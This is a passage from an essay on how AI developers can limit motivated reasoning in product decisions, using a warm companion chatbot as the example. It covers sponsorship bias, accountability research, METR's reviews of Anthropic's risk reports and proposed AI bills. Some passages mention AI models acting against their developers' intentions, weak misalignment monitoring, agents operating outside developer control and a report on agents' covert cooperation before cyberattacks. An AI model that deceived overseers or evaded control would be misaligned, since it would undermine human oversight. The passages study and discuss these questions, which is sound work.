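The method is meant to keep an early impression from biasing later judgments. Kunda cites experiments in which people gave too much weight to what they learned first, especially under time pressure. The effect was weaker when they expected to justify their conclusions. People at a launch meeting may judge the dependence figures more leniently if they first see a chart of delighted users than if they first hear about a lawsuit. The order of the slides would matter less if one person had already scored comfort and another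 dependence, each giving written reasons and not seeing the other's score.

The best evidence for the method comes from job interviews. Interviewers who ask every candidate the same questions and rate each quality separately generally predict job performance better than those who just have a conversation. But a developer can't assume that separate scoring will work equally well for releases. Employers make many similar decisions and can later see who did well, while a developer releases few similar products and may never learn how they affected people's lives.

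Separate scores also leave open how much each factor should count. In small experiments by Uhlmann and Cohen, people evaluated men and women for stereotypically male jobs, such as police chief. The candidate's gender affected which qualities, such as toughness or skill at communicating, the evaluators thought the job required, usually to the man's advantage. It did not affect how they rated the candidate on those qualities, so they could have scored every quality fairly and still chosen the man.

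Suppose a developer gives these invented scores out of ten, with a high score always being good:

| | Comfort after a chat | Relief from loneliness after months | Freedom from dependence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm version | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Current version | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

The versions tie. Weighting comfort 10% more than the other factors would make the warm version win 17.8 to 17.5, while weighting dependence 10% more would make it lose 17.4 to 17.7. Either change sounds modest, but anyone who has seen the scores knows which version it would favor. The team should therefore agree on the weights, or at least on which factor matters most, before it sees the scores.

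The rule should also let people leave a score open. Nobody knows how years with a warm chatbot affect someone who wants a companion, and scoring that effect as a 5 would look like a finding that it is neutral. Suppose the team adds a column for this effect, gives the current version a 5, and enters a range of 2 to 8 for the warm one. The warm version's total then runs from 19 to 25, against 22 for the current version. A small change to the weight of comfort won't settle which version is better, so the team would do better to spend its time on a longer trial.

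## Does independent judgment limit motivated reasoning?

The developer would probably still run a longer trial of the warm chatbot, choosing what to measure, holding the data and deciding whether to launch. Outsiders have less reason to want a particular answer, but they can help only as far as the developer or the law allows. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers, for example, all opposed the erotic mode for ChatGPT but had no power to block it.

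Oversight can be independent in four ways. Someone other than the developer may pay for the research, choose the question, see the data or have the power to stop the release. Few arrangements offer all four. A university team with its own grant may have to rely on whatever data the developer provides, and a regulator that can block a release may rely on tests that the developer designed.

### Who pays for the research

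The best evidence on the influence of money comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

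Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independently funded ones to find that the product worked (margin of error 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). So if 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies would.

Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They could not work out how much sponsorship inflated the measured benefits, because the papers reported their size in too many different ways. They also learned little about harms. Only four papers compared results on harms, and the margin of error was wide. Company studies could have been anywhere from 36% less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results.

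The usual checks on a study's quality did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients randomly, following them up and reporting all their planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including by framing the question and presenting the conclusions. For example, a company could run a flawless trial comparing its drug with a placebo when patients need to know whether the drug beats the one they already take. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of company-sponsored studies were 17% less likely to agree with the studies' results.

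Some of the difference may arise without bias, because company-funded trials should succeed more often if companies mostly pay to test products they have good reason to think will work. Company funding also doesn't always come with larger measured benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that in animal research on statins, a type of heart drug, company-sponsored studies measured smaller benefits than others did. Of the 19 company-sponsored studies, 18 still reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others, but chance could explain that gap.

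*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 influential trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those that also had other funders. They favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% of trials without one, a difference that could be due to chance. So preregistration alone is unlikely to earn a developer trust.

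### Who chooses the question

These findings are a reason to discount a developer's research on its users' wellbeing, but not to ignore it. Suppose a chatbot that relieves loneliness would get a favourable result in 80% of trials, whoever ran them. A useless one would get a favourable result in 20% of independent trials and 40% of its developer's trials. A reader who started out 50% confident that the chatbot works should be 80% confident after a favourable independent trial, and 67% confident after a favourable trial by the developer.

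The bias could well be larger for chatbots than for drugs. Researchers broadly agree on what a heart attack is, but a chatbot developer can choose among several loneliness scales and set the cut-off for attachment almost anywhere. The developer also has less reason than a drug company to worry that a regulator will ask for the raw data.

But company involvement doesn't rule out unwelcome findings. OpenAI staff helped write the report on the OpenAI and MIT trial, and it reported that people who used ChatGPT more fared worse. The trial's main limit was that it didn't compare using ChatGPT with going without it, because no group went without it. Zhao and colleagues could make that comparison for AI because they paid people to stop using it.

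Outsiders can study some questions without a developer's help, but only on a small scale. Kirk and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people for their main trial, while detecting a rise in the rate of attachment from 0.15% to 0.18% would take roughly 290,000 people in each group. Only the developer can easily run an experiment that large, so a ban on company-run research would prevent the only trials that could detect some of the harms.

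The developer could instead pay for and run the trial but let an outside panel choose the comparison and the main outcomes. Outside statisticians would analyse the data and publish the result whatever it was. The panel might still avoid awkward questions if it hoped to be funded again the next year. The developer could reduce this risk by committing several years of funding at the start.

### When having to justify a decision helps

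A developer can also ask its staff to justify their decisions to someone outside the team. Decades of research on this kind of accountability have had mixed results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, draw on a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock and on many experiments. In some experiments, people who expected to justify themselves gave more accurate probabilities and took more notice of evidence against their views. In others, they became defensive or kept putting resources into a failing plan.

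Whether accountability improves judgment seems to depend on its timing and audience. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. People think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know. They must also be free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

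*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a theory of why these conditions matter. People who have not yet taken a position can save effort by adopting their audience's view if they know it. If they don't know it, they have to prepare for objections from every side. People who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments that they were right.

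A typical launch meeting violates most of these conditions. The product team knows that the chief executive wants growth. It has spent months on the feature and may have promised a launch date. Asking the team to defend its plan to the chief executive could easily produce a more polished argument for launching.

Experienced professionals also adapt to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement among real account managers, researchers and creative staff from advertising agencies. Having to answer for their choices sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. A launch meeting between product staff and a tone team is probably closer to this than to a laboratory experiment with students.

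A developer could tell the team at the start that an outsider will question its reasoning, then draw the outsider's name from a pool after the team has written its analysis. The team would have to prepare for a reviewer who worries about users depending on a chatbot and for one who thinks adults should be free to choose a chatbot as a companion. This would work less well once everyone in the pool was known for particular views, and not at all if the team thought the reviewers knew nothing about chatbots.

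Someone must also decide whether to judge the team by its reasoning or by its results, a choice Tetlock and Mellers discuss for intelligence analysts. Judging results rewards people for being right, but it also encourages them to manipulate the score. At the food company Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to make earnings rise steadily. Judging the reasoning avoids that problem, but staff can end up putting their effort into looking rigorous.

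When effects are diffuse, a developer may never learn the final result of a release, so it has to judge the decision mostly by the reasoning behind it. It can still ask for predictions that someone can check. If a team predicts that the share of attached users will stay below 0.16% after six months, an outsider can compare that prediction with the actual share. The outsider should also control the definition of attachment, because a team with a bonus at stake could meet its target by moving the cut-off.

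### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders check its reasoning more than most developers have, though only about catastrophic risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three reviewers, who work with the evaluation group METR, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts, and METR did not change any of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

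Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If the next model released is more capable, limited ability may no longer keep the risk low.

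The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Outsiders can also catch simple mistakes. In an earlier review, METR (2026) checked the part of Anthropic's February report about models automating research and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey of 16 people. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low from the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

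Anthropic's policy did not require most of this scrutiny. Version 3.0, from February 2026, required outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model (a very high bar) and the company had removed a significant amount from the public version. GovAI noted that an outside party would check each year whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, but warned that the company would otherwise be "grading its own homework".

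In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The company hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems about as well as it does.

METR published its first results from this wider access in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. This disagreement is substantial because such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

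Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's broader findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

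In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" claims about whether humans could lose control of AI. An auditor needs settled methods and standard claims to check, and this field has neither. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence public so that researchers can develop standards. The same argument applies to emotional dependence, which has no agreed cut-off and no test shown to predict long-term harm.

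Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it gives METR.

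The objection about authority is stronger. Few people understand these systems well, so many of them are bound to know each other. METR has also published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, two of them after Gyges wrote. But in all three reviews METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR rejected it.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it can't count as an outside opinion because Anthropic trained Claude.

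The METR reviews described here cover misaligned models and automated research, not diffuse harms or benefits. They do not test Anthropic's argument that the world gains from having the company at the frontier. METR had earlier run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered only the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control.

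A developer could invite the same kind of review of a warm chatbot. The reviewers would read the A/B test results, ask how staff chose the cut-off for attachment, and check whether the figures left out people who stopped answering surveys. The developer would also have less excuse for hiding the evidence. A table showing how many users had tried and failed to cut down their use would do little to help a competitor train a better model. Conversations are private, but totals for large groups of users would not identify anyone.

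### When independent reviewers are too cautious

An outsider with no stake in a product's sales may still want to avoid blame. Drug approval is the classic example. If an official approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, their families can sue and politicians can hold hearings. If the official rejects a drug that would have saved just as many, the patients die of their disease, and their families may never hear of the drug. An official who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to be stricter than patients would like.

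Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people avoid risk and ambiguity fairly indiscriminately. They also explain how pressure can change decisions without improving them, using the example of three forecasters who are equally good at recognising countries that are developing nuclear weapons but have different thresholds for raising an alarm. A forecaster who answers to politicians who would be furious about a missed weapons programme can satisfy them by raising the alarm more often, but will then accuse more innocent countries as well as miss fewer programmes.

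A reviewer of chatbot features would face a similar choice. To use invented figures, suppose developers propose 100 features, of which 60 would each do users one unit of good and 40 would harm them. The reviewer can't always tell which are which.

| | Helpful features approved | Harmful features approved | Net good if each harmful feature does 1 unit of harm | Net good if each does 3 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
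| Lenient reviewer | 54 | 16 | 38 | 6 |
| Strict reviewer | 30 | 4 | 26 | 18 |

The strict reviewer does better if a harmful feature does more than twice as much harm as a helpful one does good, and the lenient reviewer does better otherwise. But the public would see 16 harmful launches under the lenient reviewer and four under the strict one, but not the 30 helpful features that the strict reviewer rejected. A reviewer who answers only for visible harm would therefore be strict either way.

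The FDA's record does not show a simple bias towards blocking or approving products. In August 2026, as Anderson reported, a federal appeals court overturned the agency's decisions to block more than 1.2 million flavoured e-cigarette products. But at the meeting on therapy chatbots, a consumer advocate complained that the agency approves too many products first and looks for problems later. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the agency has the balance right. Finding out would require estimating how much good the rejected products would have done, and hardly anyone has a reason to collect that evidence.

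Another reason advisers on wellbeing may lean towards caution is that clinicians meet people whose use of a chatbot has gone badly. People who feel better after talking to a chatbot have no reason to make an appointment.

A cautious adviser won't necessarily offset an eager developer's bias, because whoever makes the final decision prevails and the two biases have no reason to be equally strong. A better remedy is to hold reviewers accountable both for blocking helpful features and for allowing harmful ones. They could estimate in writing what users would lose if a feature were blocked and what harm they would expect if it were allowed. The developer could also offer a few of the milder rejected features to a small, random group of willing adults for a limited time. If most turned out to be helpful, the reviewers would know that they had been too strict.

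### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who sees the data | Who can stop the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory council | Usually the developer | Mostly the developer | Members see what the developer shows them | The developer |
| Outside audit, such as METR's | Varies | The auditor and the developer | The auditor sees a lot, the public much less | The developer |
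| Data access for researchers | Often universities or public funders | The researchers | The researchers, within privacy limits | The developer |
| Liability | Both sides in a lawsuit | The people who sue | Both sides and the court | Mostly the developer, under threat of damages |
| Licensing | Usually the developer, for the studies | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

An advisory council is the least independent arrangement, but it is quick and can influence a product before it is built. A developer could easily strengthen its council by letting members choose their own questions and publish their advice. The council would still have no veto, but the public could see when the developer ignored it.

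Giving outside researchers access to data is especially useful for studying diffuse effects, because they can ask questions that neither the developer nor a regulator has thought of. One team might check whether warm chatbots affect sleep, and another whether they help people who have recently lost a partner. Several teams could also analyse the same data to find out how much their answers depend on their methods. But research is slow, and a team that received data at launch might publish its results after the developer had replaced the model.

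Liability works best for concentrated harm, and the threat of lawsuits gives a developer too little reason to avoid small, widespread harms. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of suicides among its users from 10 to 12 per 100,000 each year. It causes one in six of the deaths, but no one could tell from the statistics which ones. A civil court usually asks whether the product more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures alone every family would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the extra deaths. Chat logs can sometimes settle an individual case, as they might in the lawsuit over the woman who stopped taking her seizure medication. They won't help someone who has become slightly lonelier, who would have little reason to sue anyway.

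Only licensing lets an outsider stop a release, and it also puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a licensing agency can be too cautious or give in to political pressure, as the dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes suggests. And the public can't judge its decisions if the agency works in secret. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models but did not publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

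Developers can also try to influence the laws that will govern them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, said the draft would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, but listed other laws and safeguards it had supported to its own disadvantage. A company that knows the technology can give lawmakers useful advice, but it shouldn't decide how strong the evidence must be before the government can block its models.

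By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would make oversight independent in different ways. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator used its power to block a model. The MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see data that few outsiders can see now.

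All three bills concern dangerous frontier models, and a friendlier tone doesn't make a model more dangerous in the usual sense. Under any of them, a developer could probably make its chatbot warmer without having to show how the change affected lonely users. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot isn't a third party. The widower's daughter is one, but she would struggle to persuade a court that a chatbot acted against her by keeping her father company.
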